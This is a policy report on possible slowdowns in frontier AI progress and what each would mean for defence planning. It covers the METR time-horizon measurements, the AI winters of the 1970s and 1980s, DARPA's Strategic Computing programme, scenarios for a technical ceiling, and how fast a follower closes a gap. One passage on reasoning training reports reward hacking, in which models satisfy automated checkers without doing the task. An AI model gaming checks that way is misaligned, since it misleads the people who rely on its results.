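# AI Slowdown Scenarios and What Each Would Mean for Defence

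## What an AI slowdown is and why defence planners consider one

An AI slowdown is a lasting fall in the rate at which the most capable artificial intelligence systems improve. There is no good evidence that one has begun, and most measurements from 2026 suggest the opposite. Defence ministries still have reason to consider one, because they order ships, aircraft and missiles that take ten years or more to build and then serve for decades. Every such order depends on a guess, often unstated, about what AI will be able to do during that time.

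Major weapons take years to develop and stay in service for decades, while AI models change within months. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper from the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, give the example of the US Navy's Columbia class submarine. Work on the first boat formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the Navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even a modest change to a nuclear warhead typically takes about ten years. By contrast, the first *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of the field for governments, came out in January 2025, and its editors were publishing an update by that October. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the field was moving too fast for one annual report.

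Generous and colleagues describe defence planning as keeping a country's development of weapons and defences in step with the pace of science and technology, which determines the options an adversary has for defeating them. Slow procurement is tolerable while science is also slow, or at least predictable. They argue that AI puts the two out of step, and their evidence comes from civilian research. In the regular competition for predicting the shapes of proteins, accuracy on the hardest proteins rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. At that rate, matching the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years would have taken until the 2070s. The AI weather model FourCastNet runs 45,000 times faster than conventional simulation, a gain that faster chips alone would not have delivered until 2045.

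These cases show that the science clock can jump. They are weaker evidence that it will keep running fast, because they were chosen from areas where AI had already succeeded. The advances had not led to any weapon either. As of November 2025, the paper that presents them identified no AI breakthrough with the potential to undermine American military superiority.

They worry that science will advance too fast. But a ministry that responds by rebuilding its plans around rapid AI progress becomes exposed to a slowdown. Suppose a navy scraps its crewed minehunters and buys uncrewed ones, expecting the AI of 2032 to supply software that nobody can write today. That expectation is a planning assumption, meaning that the plan treats it as true and would need revision if it were false. If AI progress slows in 2028, the navy will have given up its old ships without getting the software it needs for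 the new ones.

### Four rates that can part company

In this report, a slowdown is a lasting decline in the pace of progress in frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models existing at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. One cancelled release or six months of little progress does not count. Models can still improve during a slowdown, often considerably. A slowdown so complete that the best systems hardly improve for years is called a stall.

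Defence ministries are affected by how fast the best models improve, and also by how fast the price of a given capability falls. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) put the median researcher's use of AI agents in October at $2,400 a day at list prices, and the 90th-percentile researcher's at $23,000. Few headquarters could spend that on each staff officer. If the work that cost $2,400 cost $24 instead, a great deal would change for armed forces even if the best models stopped improving.

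Capability also spreads from the leading developers to others. One route is through open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In January 2025 the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a system trained for a fraction of what Western competitors spent, and China has since become the leader in open-weight systems, according to the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). This spread directly affects threat assessment, the judgement of what an adversary can do and intends to do, now and over a planning period. If the leaders slow down and the followers do not, the gap closes, and a country that relied on its lead is worse off even though nothing dramatic has happened at the frontier.

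The last of the four is military use, which depends on adoption, meaning the spread of an existing technology into use with the training and organisation it needs. In late 2025 the United States had little ability to apply the most powerful models to its most important defence needs. Generous and colleagues attribute this mostly to a lack of computing infrastructure and to slow policy and procurement. Armed forces that far behind could keep gaining from AI for years after the most advanced models stopped improving.

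These rates affect one another. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI will have more users because it will be more reliable, but it accepts that legal and organisational barriers could limit adoption even as capability rises. Partly for this reason, it scores capability, access and adoption separately, and defence planners would benefit from doing the same.

### Compute, algorithmic progress and time horizons

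Most explanations of AI progress involve two factors, compute and algorithmic progress. Compute is the processing power used to train, test or run AI models. For example, the same model gets more hard mathematics questions right when it uses more compute to work through more intermediate steps before answering. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gets more capability from the same compute. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives the example of a public contest in which volunteers train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as they can. On standardised hardware, 82 separate improvements to the method cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes.

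Measuring the result is harder. The best-known measure is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, where length means how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. Testers time paid professionals on a range of tasks, run an AI agent on the same tasks several times, and fit a curve for the agent's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows a 50% chance of success. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on an early measurement. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and succeeded on only some attempts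 at the rest.

The figure measures difficulty, not how long the agent works. An agent usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would. The tasks are tidy, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have results that a computer can check. METR compares the human timings to those of a new hire or freelancer who has never seen the project before.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

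The horizon has risen steeply. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts it at about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. By May, a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos had reached roughly 16 hours, the point beyond which METR's tasks could no longer measure the horizon reliably. METR then built harder tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months.

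A slowdown would now start from that level. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold in a year, from 40 hours to 400 by late 2027. METR (2026) estimates that the horizon has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. A return to that pace would bring it to about 130 hours instead. That would clearly be a slowdown, even though the best models' horizon would still more than triple in twelve months. In a stall, the horizon would stay near 40 hours.

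The measurement is rough enough to make progress look faster or slower than it is. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the same GPT-5 model's horizon rose by 55%, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The testers had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. The estimated range for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5 hours to 66. A change of task set could just as easily produce an apparent slowdown, so a planner should want to see several measures slow at the same time before concluding that progress has slowed.

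METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in the research itself and ruled out faster growth in compute as the cause. It saw no major obstacle to another twelve months of progress, but said it was not confident of this. Outsiders can check little of the assessment because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

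AI agents perform much less impressively on messier work. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours in October, up sharply from 23% in March. The October figure suggests even odds of success on perhaps two or three hours of real work inside OpenAI, compared with a week on METR's tasks. Using a stricter standard of 80% success, Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* about nine minutes for Google and 16 for OpenAI, less than a thirtieth of what extrapolation from benchmark scores would suggest. Part of this gap comes from how task length is measured, since a company's own staff do familiar work much faster than METR's freelancers would, but Naam finds the gap too wide for this alone to explain. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on actual tasks from the research group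 Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

The most advanced AI systems are therefore improving very fast at work that a machine can check, but from a much lower base at work that needs judgement. Staff work, intelligence analysis and command all require a lot of judgement. If AI progress slowed tomorrow, armed forces would have very capable tools for software and cyber operations, but unproven ones for much of their other work.

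### Scenarios and forecasts

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, consider it plausible that progress up to 2030 slows or levels off, continues at its present rate, or accelerates dramatically. That is an honest answer, but it is hard to plan with. A forecaster would put numbers on it, and Cotra (2026) gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. Seven weeks later Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours, and Cotra judged the forecast much too conservative. The week-long horizon of November is near the top of that range, allowing for the change of tasks.

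A forecast is useful when it can be proved wrong in this way, but extrapolating it over the life of a weapons programme doesn't give planners a workable basis for specifying something like a submarine. Over ten years, the time horizon would grow by a factor of about ten billion if it doubled every 3.6 months, and about 145,000 if it doubled every seven months.

A scenario is a coherent story about a possible future, written to test plans rather than to estimate what is likely. The Government Office for Science, which advises the British government, published a set of AI scenarios in June 2026. For the original 2023 version, the team picked five matters that were both important for AI and highly uncertain, and gave each two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030, which made 32 possible combinations. The team checked every outcome against every other and discarded the combinations that made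 no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 edition has five new scenarios and uses five-point scales for six uncertainties: capability, distribution and access, security, adoption, labour displacement, and global cooperation.

AI progress slows in two of the five scenarios. The office declined to estimate how likely any scenario is, reasoning that more data and calculation cannot settle uncertainty this deep, so the count does not imply a 40% chance of a slowdown. Even at the lowest level on the office's capability scale, AI in 2030 is substantially better than in 2026.

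The navy with its minehunters can use such a scenario to test whether its plan would still work. If it would not, the navy can buy a hedge, a measure that costs something now and limits the loss if the main planning assumption proves wrong. It might, for example, keep three of the old ships and train crews for them. It can also choose signposts, observable events that show which scenario is coming about. The navy cannot use this method to work out how much the hedge is worth, because that depends on how likely the bad case is. Someone with a budget eventually has to make a rough estimate of that likelihood.

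### The pathways

AI research has been through lean periods before, known as AI winters, and a new slowdown could come about through several pathways. A pathway is a cause and the chain of events through which it leads to a slowdown.

- Present methods could reach a technical ceiling, where more data and compute bring little further gain.
- Compute could grow more slowly, because developers cannot get enough chips, electricity or data centres.
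- Investors could lose faith and withdraw the money that pays for ever larger experiments.
- A war could cut off the supply of advanced chips.
- Governments could slow development on purpose, by law at home or by agreement with each other.
- Developers could keep their strongest models to themselves, so that everyone outside sees a slowdown whether or not one is taking place within.

The last of these fits the definition least well, because an unreleased model is still part of the frontier. It is also already partly happening. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had three internal models better than anything the public had seen when METR examined its data. Slow adoption by the armed forces largely determines how soon a military would notice any of the six, but it is not itself a pathway because it leaves the frontier unchanged.

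## How earlier AI slowdowns affected defence research

The first AI winter came in the 1970s and the second began in the late 1980s. An AI winter is a loss of confidence and funding, which differs slightly from a slowdown in what the best systems can do. Speech recognition, for instance, improved quickly in 1986 and 1987, as the second winter was starting. But the American military funded much of early AI, so the winters are the closest precedent for what happens to defence research when AI falls short of expectations.

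### The 1970s

In Britain, the slowdown began with a report by James Lighthill, a Cambridge professor known for his work on fluid dynamics. According to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, the head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university science, asked Lighthill for a review to help decide which AI projects to support. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill presented it as the view of a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) included the review alongside comments from four other scientists. The review was damning, and British universities lost much of their AI funding. Because the council was a civilian body, any harm to British defence came indirectly, through universities training fewer researchers.

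In the United States, the military itself pulled back from open-ended AI research. During the 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, today the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), had given money to a few universities and asked for little in return. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Fikes and Garvey, 2020) mentions a computing project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that spent about a third of its $2.3 million a year on AI with few specific objectives. In 1970 Senator Mike Mansfield, who like many Americans thought the Pentagon was out of control over Vietnam, persuaded Congress to bar it from research with no direct military use. Congress repealed the Mansfield Amendment a year later. The Pentagon still kept the stricter rules, as *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) explains. DARPA commissioned that history and later stopped paying for it.

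George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, applied those rules enthusiastically. He wanted milestones and deliverables from every project, and he thought AI researchers expected the Pentagon to hand out money on request. At the start of the decade, about 60% of the computing office's money went to basic research and 40% to applied work. Under Heilmeier, those proportions roughly reversed while the total stayed flat. He drastically cut funding for speech understanding because, in Roland and Shiman's account, the work had missed its benchmarks. Projects with an obvious military use did well under him, including a simulated Navy command centre and the networking research that led to the internet.

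DARPA's total budget shrank after inflation from 1970 to 1976. AI researchers had certainly promised too much, but they also depended on Pentagon funding just when Congress was angriest with the Pentagon.

### Strategic Computing

By 1983, Japan had announced a national programme to build intelligent computers and Ronald Reagan was expanding the US defence budget. DARPA asked Congress for money to create machine intelligence, and over the next ten years it spent an extra $1 billion on a programme called Strategic Computing. Robert Kahn, who ran the agency's computing office, wanted to advance chips, computer design and AI software together and see what became possible. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, doubted that Washington would pay for that. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* recounts that Cooper was willing to name particular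 military products in advance, which Kahn thought rather pointless given how uncertain research is.

Cooper got his way. The Army was promised an autonomous land vehicle, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to advise fighter pilots in the cockpit, and the Navy a battle management system to help fleet commanders plan.

All three needed AI software that did not exist yet. DARPA put much of its hope in expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules taken from human specialists. Each existing system worked in a narrow field, such as diagnosing blood infections. DARPA therefore hired two start-ups with roots at Stanford University, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to write general-purpose versions that engineers could adapt to almost any task.

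Strategic Computing's funding fell short almost at once, for reasons that had little to do with AI. The plan called for $95 million in 1985 and $150 million a year after that. DARPA spent only $68 million in 1985, largely because some of the chip research had moved to Reagan's missile defence programme. In December 1985 Reagan signed the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which forced cuts across the government to reduce the deficit. He exempted missile defence, so other military research lost more. Strategic Computing had about $104 million to spend in 1986, against a request for $142 million, and slightly less in 1987.

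Then the commercial market for AI collapsed. Laboratories and companies had been buying Lisp machines, computers built to run the programming language AI researchers preferred, but ordinary workstations overtook these machines in the late 1980s. Expert-system firms were also releasing products more slowly than their investors expected. One of these firms, Teknowledge, finished its general-purpose system late, and the system fell well short of what the company had promised. It was also written in Lisp, while General Motors, one of the company's main investors, wanted its expert systems in the more common language C. Teknowledge went back to consulting and merged with another firm in 1989.

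Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician who took over DARPA's computing office in September 1987, thought the whole enterprise was premature. He compared it to rowing to the moon, which no number of extra oarsmen would make possible. He believed each expert system succeeded through clever programming for one narrow case, so there was no general principle for building a universal one. The office's budget for AI and robotics fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million in 1989.

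The AI winter did not show in Strategic Computing's total budget, however, which peaked at $132 million in 1988. Schwartz favoured parallel computers, which work on many parts of a problem at once and were making visible progress.

The land vehicle was the first of the promised systems to end, when DARPA cancelled it in April 1988 after spending more than $13 million on the first phase. At a demonstration in November 1987, it had averaged 14 kilometres an hour on a road and steered around plastic dustbins at up to 8. The engineers at Martin Marietta, the defence contractor that built it, had to give one public demonstration after another, so they used whatever existing software would get them through the next one and were wary of the new research the vehicle was supposed to use. The Army had no requirement for a robot vehicle, and one officer complained that this one was huge, slow and painted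 white, and would make an easy target. The pilot's associate yielded some useful components but also ended early.

Some people who worked on Strategic Computing blamed the budget cuts for its failures. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's book, suggests that many of the goals were premature. The second explanation fits the land vehicle better. Schwartz raised the budget of Navlab, a parallel project at Carnegie Mellon University, yet by 1991 its researchers had concluded that no single vision system could cope with every kind of road, let alone open country.

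The Navy did much better, because rules could capture much of what a naval planner does but very little of what a driver sees. DARPA installed early versions of its system at the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor and improved them with the staff who would use them. By 1987, an expert system that tracked the readiness of ships and helped assign them could do in 90 minutes what had taken the staff 15 hours.

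### What survived

The most famous military success of early AI came midway through the second AI winter. In 1990, as American forces were starting to move to Saudi Arabia before the Gulf War, Ted Kral of the contractor BBN thought of using AI to help plan the transport. The result was DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. People still wrote the plans, and DART checked whether they were feasible. According to Fikes and Garvey, DART cut the time this took from four days to hours. They call it the first major operational use of AI by the military, though the Pacific Fleet has a fair claim to an earlier one.

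People often say that DART paid back everything DARPA had spent on AI over 30 years. Hedberg (2002) attributes this claim to Victor Reis, who was DARPA's director during the war. The amount varies between versions. One from the mid-1990s has DART repaying 30 years of AI spending by the entire US government, while Roland and Shiman report more cautiously that it "is said" to have justified what Strategic Computing spent on AI. Reis ran the agency that had paid for the research, so his remark is good evidence that DARPA was delighted with DART, but confirming the sum would require an itemised account of the savings.

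Other work carried on under new names. By the early 1990s DARPA had quietly dropped machine intelligence as a goal and taken up "high performance computing", keeping much of the old strategy and even the pyramid diagram from the old programme. Businesses also avoided the term "AI" in the 1990s and early 2000s, selling it as rule-based automation or software agents because customers associated the term with poor returns, as Vincent Carchidi recounts in Nextgov's *The AI bubble in Defense*.

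When AI is in fashion, the reverse happens and more work gets labelled AI. Breaking Defense (2024) describes ARTIV, a military program for planning airlift. Its core is ordinary mathematical optimisation, which finds the best combination of aircraft, crews, routes and bases. The part that might count as AI then estimates how an enemy could respond to the plan. Counting projects with AI in the title therefore exaggerates both the booms and the winters. An intelligence analyst should be slow to conclude that a rival has given up on AI just because it has stopped using the word.

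Neural networks learn from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and they underlie today's frontier models. Their defence funding did not rise and fall with that of other AI. American defence agencies paid for the first practical neural network, the Mark I Perceptron, hoping that it would recognise targets. Strategic Computing later left neural networks largely unfunded, but Schwartz started a small programme on them while cutting most other AI. Carnegie Mellon used neural networks in the second Navlab, a converted Army vehicle that drove at up to 62 miles an hour on the highway. The first Navlab had borrowed its software design from a speech project that Heilmeier had cancelled a decade earlier.

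Good ideas survived both AI winters, usually in universities and on modest budgets, but they took a very long time to become useful to an army. In *Are We Due for an AI Winter?*, published in The National Interest, Carchidi writes that a shortage of data and computing power held neural networks back until the early 2010s, and urges the Pentagon to support alternatives to the dominant methods. Army engineers at Fort Hood did not use a heavy off-road vehicle from RACER, DARPA's latest autonomy programme, in a breaching demonstration until October 2025 (DARPA, 2026), 37 years after the agency cancelled its earlier white vehicle.

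### Whether the comparison holds

These episodes may be a poor guide to a future slowdown, because funding for AI has since moved largely from the state to companies. The federal government's share of spending on American computer research was already falling then, from about two-thirds in the 1950s to a quarter by 1975 and 15% by 1979. But AI was unusual in still having few paying customers, so one DARPA official could change the direction of the field, as Heilmeier did in the 1970s and Schwartz did in the 1980s. Both changes affected Frederick Hayes-Roth, first as a young researcher on the cancelled speech project and then as head of research at Teknowledge.

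No defence official has that kind of power now. As Nextgov points out, private companies made the most important AI advances of the past fifteen years or so, and they made them for commercial customers. A new Mansfield Amendment would hurt military laboratories and some universities but would hardly affect frontier AI research. A ministry also can no longer keep that research advancing by protecting its own research budget.

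Private investment does not rule out an AI winter. Teknowledge and the makers of Lisp machines also had private investors, and DARPA's contracts outlasted those investors' enthusiasm. Unlike Teknowledge, today's leading developers have large revenue from products that people already use. That revenue could pay for a good deal of research even if investors lost confidence, though perhaps not on the present scale.

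If companies did retreat, governments might take over some of the work, as the Pentagon did when it built up the field in the 1960s. Nextgov is doubtful about the United States, which has the money but has let its support for basic science decline, and might just fund the same mainstream methods that companies had been pursuing. China, India or the Gulf states could step in instead. American planners can't assume, as they could in 1975, that the research that survives an AI winter will be in American laboratories.

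Ownership has changed as well. The Pacific Fleet ran its expert system on computers at its own headquarters, so it could keep using the system whatever happened to Teknowledge or to DARPA's budget. Armed forces that use a frontier model through a company's servers cannot be sure of keeping access if the company gets into trouble.

The lessons about how to run a military programme still apply more than the others do, because they never depended on who funded the research. The Navy took AI that mostly worked, gave it to the people who needed it, and kept the benefit when research funding moved elsewhere. The land vehicle's designers promised capabilities first and relied on research to deliver them in time. A navy that scrapped its minehunters early would be making the same bet without a fallback, whereas the Army in 1988 still had all its old vehicles.

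## A technical ceiling on AI capability

DARPA's land vehicle stopped improving because its designers' methods were inadequate for open country, and a bigger budget would not have changed that. The methods behind today's frontier models could reach a similar limit, and developers would then see very little improvement from adding data and compute as before.

### How present methods could stop paying off

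Training a frontier model begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. Models improve in a fairly regular way as developers increase the amount of text, the compute and the number of parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. The OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers have more than quadrupled the compute used to train frontier models every year since 2010.

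A scaling law is a pattern in past results and is not guaranteed to continue. It could also continue but stop being useful, if models kept getting better at predicting text without getting better at any task people care about. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025 as its largest model, raised this worry. It cost $150 per million tokens (word fragments) of output, against $10 for an updated version of the older GPT-4o, yet people who compared the two models' answers did not prefer it. But it was clearly better than earlier models on benchmarks. Users did not prefer GPT-5 either, though it scored 99.6% on a mathematics competition where GPT-4o had scored 42%. Most people never ask a chatbot to do competition mathematics, so they could easily have missed the improvement.

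Since 2024, developers have relied increasingly on a second stage of training, in which they give the model problems with known answers and reward the step-by-step reasoning that reaches them. This has worked very well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, but the gains seem to spread to other work less readily than those from pretraining. A model can also learn to satisfy the checker without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on METR's tasks of more than eight hours. If reasoning training works only where answers are easy to check, it would do little for much of military work, because no program can check a commander's judgement of what an enemy will do next.

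This second stage also seemed likely to slow soon. Developers were increasing its compute about tenfold a year from a small base, while total training compute grew only fourfold, so Hobbs and colleagues expected the faster growth to end in about 2026. A forecast from early that year, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, predicted that growth in the time horizon would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but it had not done so by November 2026.

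Training data could also run short. The web is growing more slowly than developers' demand for text, and a rising share of it is AI-generated, which can make it worse as training material. Developers have turned to video, audio and machine-made practice problems, and Hobbs and colleagues think this can keep datasets growing until 2030. But practice problems are easiest to make where answers are easy to check, and nobody has a large set of worked examples for tasks such as running a brigade headquarters under attack.

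Finally, today's models learn almost nothing from use after their release. A model's context window, the text it can consider at once, can in some cases hold the equivalent of eight novels, but the model loses all of it when the session ends. Engineers can give the model a database for notes or train it further on new material, but people have to start and supervise that training. An AI assistant in a headquarters would therefore begin each morning with no memory of earlier work beyond its notes. Better notes and larger windows may or may not eventually come close to real learning.

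A new idea could remove any of these limits. Between 2012 and 2023, algorithmic progress halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, supplied more than a tenth of that gain, but most of it came from many smaller ideas. Progress would slow if researchers had already found the easy ideas. It might also slow if compute became scarce, since the benefits of some of the best ideas appear only in very large models.

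### The OECD and British scenarios

Hobbs and colleagues set out four scenarios for 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios. Most of the specialists they consulted expected something between "Progress Slows" and "Progress Continues", though some considered a halt plausible.

In "Progress Stalls", the best systems of mid-2030 closely resemble those of 2025. They have extensive knowledge and handle short, clearly specified tasks, but they lose track of longer ones, and people have to supply the context and check the results. Companies keep finding new uses for them. The paper's historical parallel is the passenger aircraft, whose speed rose sharply between 1930 and 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots because drag rises steeply near the speed of sound.

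The parallel with airliner speeds is slightly misleading for defence. Air forces went on to fly at two and three times the speed of sound because they would pay for speed that airlines could not sell. A state might likewise keep pushing AI past the point where commercial customers lose interest. Aircraft designers also knew roughly where the sound barrier was, but nobody has identified an equivalent for AI.

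AI progress could stall if larger models and reasoning training both disappoint and no new method replaces them, as happened before the earlier AI winters. AI might also do little to speed up its own development. In one 2025 trial, experienced programmers worked about 20% more slowly with AI tools while believing they were faster, although trials elsewhere found gains of 26% and 30%. METR later found that AI caused most of the speed-up at Anthropic, which weakens this part of the case for a stall. The main argument against a stall is that it requires almost five years without a useful new method, which would be a sharp break with the record. Even disappointing returns from scale would bring some improvement.

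"Progress Slows" is easier to believe. Antibiotic research followed a similar path, with rapid discoveries from the 1940s to the 1960s until existing methods had few easy finds left. Each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has used roughly a hundred times the compute of the one before, so even a modest fall in returns could make the next generation hard to justify. However, developers are spending heavily on training for particular skills, which could produce rapid progress even if each skill transfers poorly to other tasks.

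Hobbs and colleagues made the scenarios concrete by projecting METR's 2025 time horizons forward. The stall scenario assumes one more doubling and no further growth. In "Progress Slows", each doubling takes 30% longer than the last, and in "Progress Continues", doublings continue at the earlier pace.

| Task, at 50% success | Best AI in 2025 | Stalls, 2030 | Slows, 2030 | Continues, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
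| Software engineering | 2 hours 17 minutes | 4 hours | 2 days | 24 days |
| Navigating websites | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes | 1 hour | 14 days |
| Moving a simulated robot arm | 1.8 minutes | 3 minutes | 1 hour | 2 days |
| Driving without human help | 93 minutes | 3 hours | 10 hours | 1 day |

Each day in the table is 24 hours of a person's work, so two days of software engineering is 48 hours, which is more than a working week.

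The Government Office for Science describes a later and gentler slowdown in "Slow Burn". Progress continues until 2028 and then slows, because compute is scarce, current model designs reach their limits and there is too little good data for specialised work. A fall in the AI market the same year adds to the slowdown. By 2030 AI writes nearly all code and outperforms experts in cybersecurity. It matches a competent human assistant on well-defined tasks, but still has trouble with open-ended ones and with retaining what it learns on the job. People remain better at strategy, negotiation and decisions that depend on values. Armed forces rely on AI in their operations, including drone warfare, and keep people involved in most uses of it.

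### A ceiling reached from here

AI has already passed the OECD's stall scenario in software. The scenario puts the horizon at four hours in 2030, but the British report gives 12 hours for February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared. By November the horizon was about 40 hours, close to the 48 hours that "Progress Slows" gives for 2030. METR changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible correction would bring 40 hours down to four. A stall may still be possible in driving, where the horizon was doubling only about every 20 months when the OECD paper was written.

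If a stall began now, the OECD's method would put the software horizon at about 80 hours in 2030, or two working weeks. If progress slowed instead, with each doubling taking 30% longer than the last, the horizon would pass 1,000 hours by mid-2030. Hobbs and colleagues stop at one month, about 730 hours, because they doubt that the measure means much beyond that. In both cases, a ministry planning for a slowdown should assume much better AI than the OECD's stall scenario describes.

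There is little sign of a ceiling yet. METR looked for obstacles in algorithms, compute and data at Anthropic and found nothing major, though Infobae notes that METR's understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work. The evidence for acceleration is less secure. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models, though even 1.1 would mean that progress had not slowed.

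None of this rules out a ceiling in two or three years. If one exists, capability should follow an S-shaped curve, rising steeply and then flattening. METR explains that the early part of such a curve looks just like exponential growth, and that tiny differences in the data produce widely different estimates of where it will level off. Planners might therefore get very little warning.

The tasks that models fail also matter more if progress stops, because armed forces would have to live with those failures. Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate does not measure reliability, which has always been the main weakness of generative AI. GPT-5's horizon at 80% success was 26 minutes, about a fifth of its horizon at 50%. If that ratio held, a model that stalled at an 80-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of about 15 hours at 80%. A programmer can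 work comfortably with a tool that fails one time in five, because the programmer tests the code, but a navy could not send an uncrewed boat into a minefield with that failure rate.

A ceiling reached from here would probably look most like "AI as a Narrow Tool", a variation on the OECD's stall scenario in which models become very strong at coding, mathematics and some kinds of design but the skill doesn't carry over to other work. In one possible storyline for planners, progress continues at its present rate until the summer of 2027, when the best models can complete software tasks of about 150 hours, roughly a working month. The next training runs cost far more but improve mathematics and coding only slightly. During 2028 developers try synthetic data, longer reasoning and larger context windows, and each helps a little. By 2029 most of their effort goes into making existing models cheaper.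 The navy that scrapped its crewed minehunters now has excellent AI help with writing control software, but its uncrewed boats still misread unfamiliar cluttered seabeds, and nobody can say when that will change.

### How quickly a follower catches up

A developer seven months behind the leader has the capability the leader had seven months ago. If the leader stops and the follower keeps moving at the leader's old pace, the gap closes in seven months. The time to catch up is the gap divided by the difference between the two speeds, with each speed expressed as a multiple of the leader's pace before the slowdown. The table shows this time for a gap of seven months.

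| | Follower at half the old pace | Follower at the old pace | Follower at twice the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader stops | 14 months | 7 months | 3.5 months |
| Leader slows to a quarter | 28 months | 9 months | 4 months |
| Leader slows to half | Never | 14 months | 5 months |

A stall removes a lead quickly under almost any assumption, but a slowdown may not. If the leader and the follower both slow to half their old pace, the follower stays just as far behind in capability and needs 14 months, instead of seven, to reach the leader's present level.

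Seven months is a reasonable guess at the real gap between American and Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports that in September 2026 Mozilla put open-weight models three to six months behind the frontier. Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months between two leading models from China and the United States, which may since have grown to nine. These figures compare only released models, so counting the leaders' unreleased ones would widen the gap. If the gap is nine months and the leader stops advancing, a follower moving at the old pace would catch up in nine months, and one at half that pace would take 18.

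A lead in AI lasts only as long as the leader keeps producing better models. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the third most capable model in the world in July. By September it had dropped to ninth as the leading developers kept improving their models, although Kimi K3 itself had not become any worse.

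The follower's pace depends partly on distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress. American companies have made it harder, partly by hiding the reasoning their models produce before answering, and Tom's Hardware reports that this is now affecting DeepSeek.

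If distillation supplies half of the follower's speed and the leaders block it completely, closing a seven-month gap takes 14 months. If they fail to block it, copying still becomes less useful as the follower catches up, because there is less left to copy. The follower might close the first five months of the gap at full speed and the last two at half speed, which would take nine months. A stall also helps the follower because the leaders' models stop improving. The leaders still have to sell access to their best models, and any customer's account could be used to copy them.

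Distillation alone cannot take a follower past the leader. If a technical ceiling causes the slowdown, other ways of catching up cannot do so either, because the follower is using much the same methods and will hit the same limit. Several developers will probably end up at roughly the same level until one of them finds a new method.

### What parity would mean for defence

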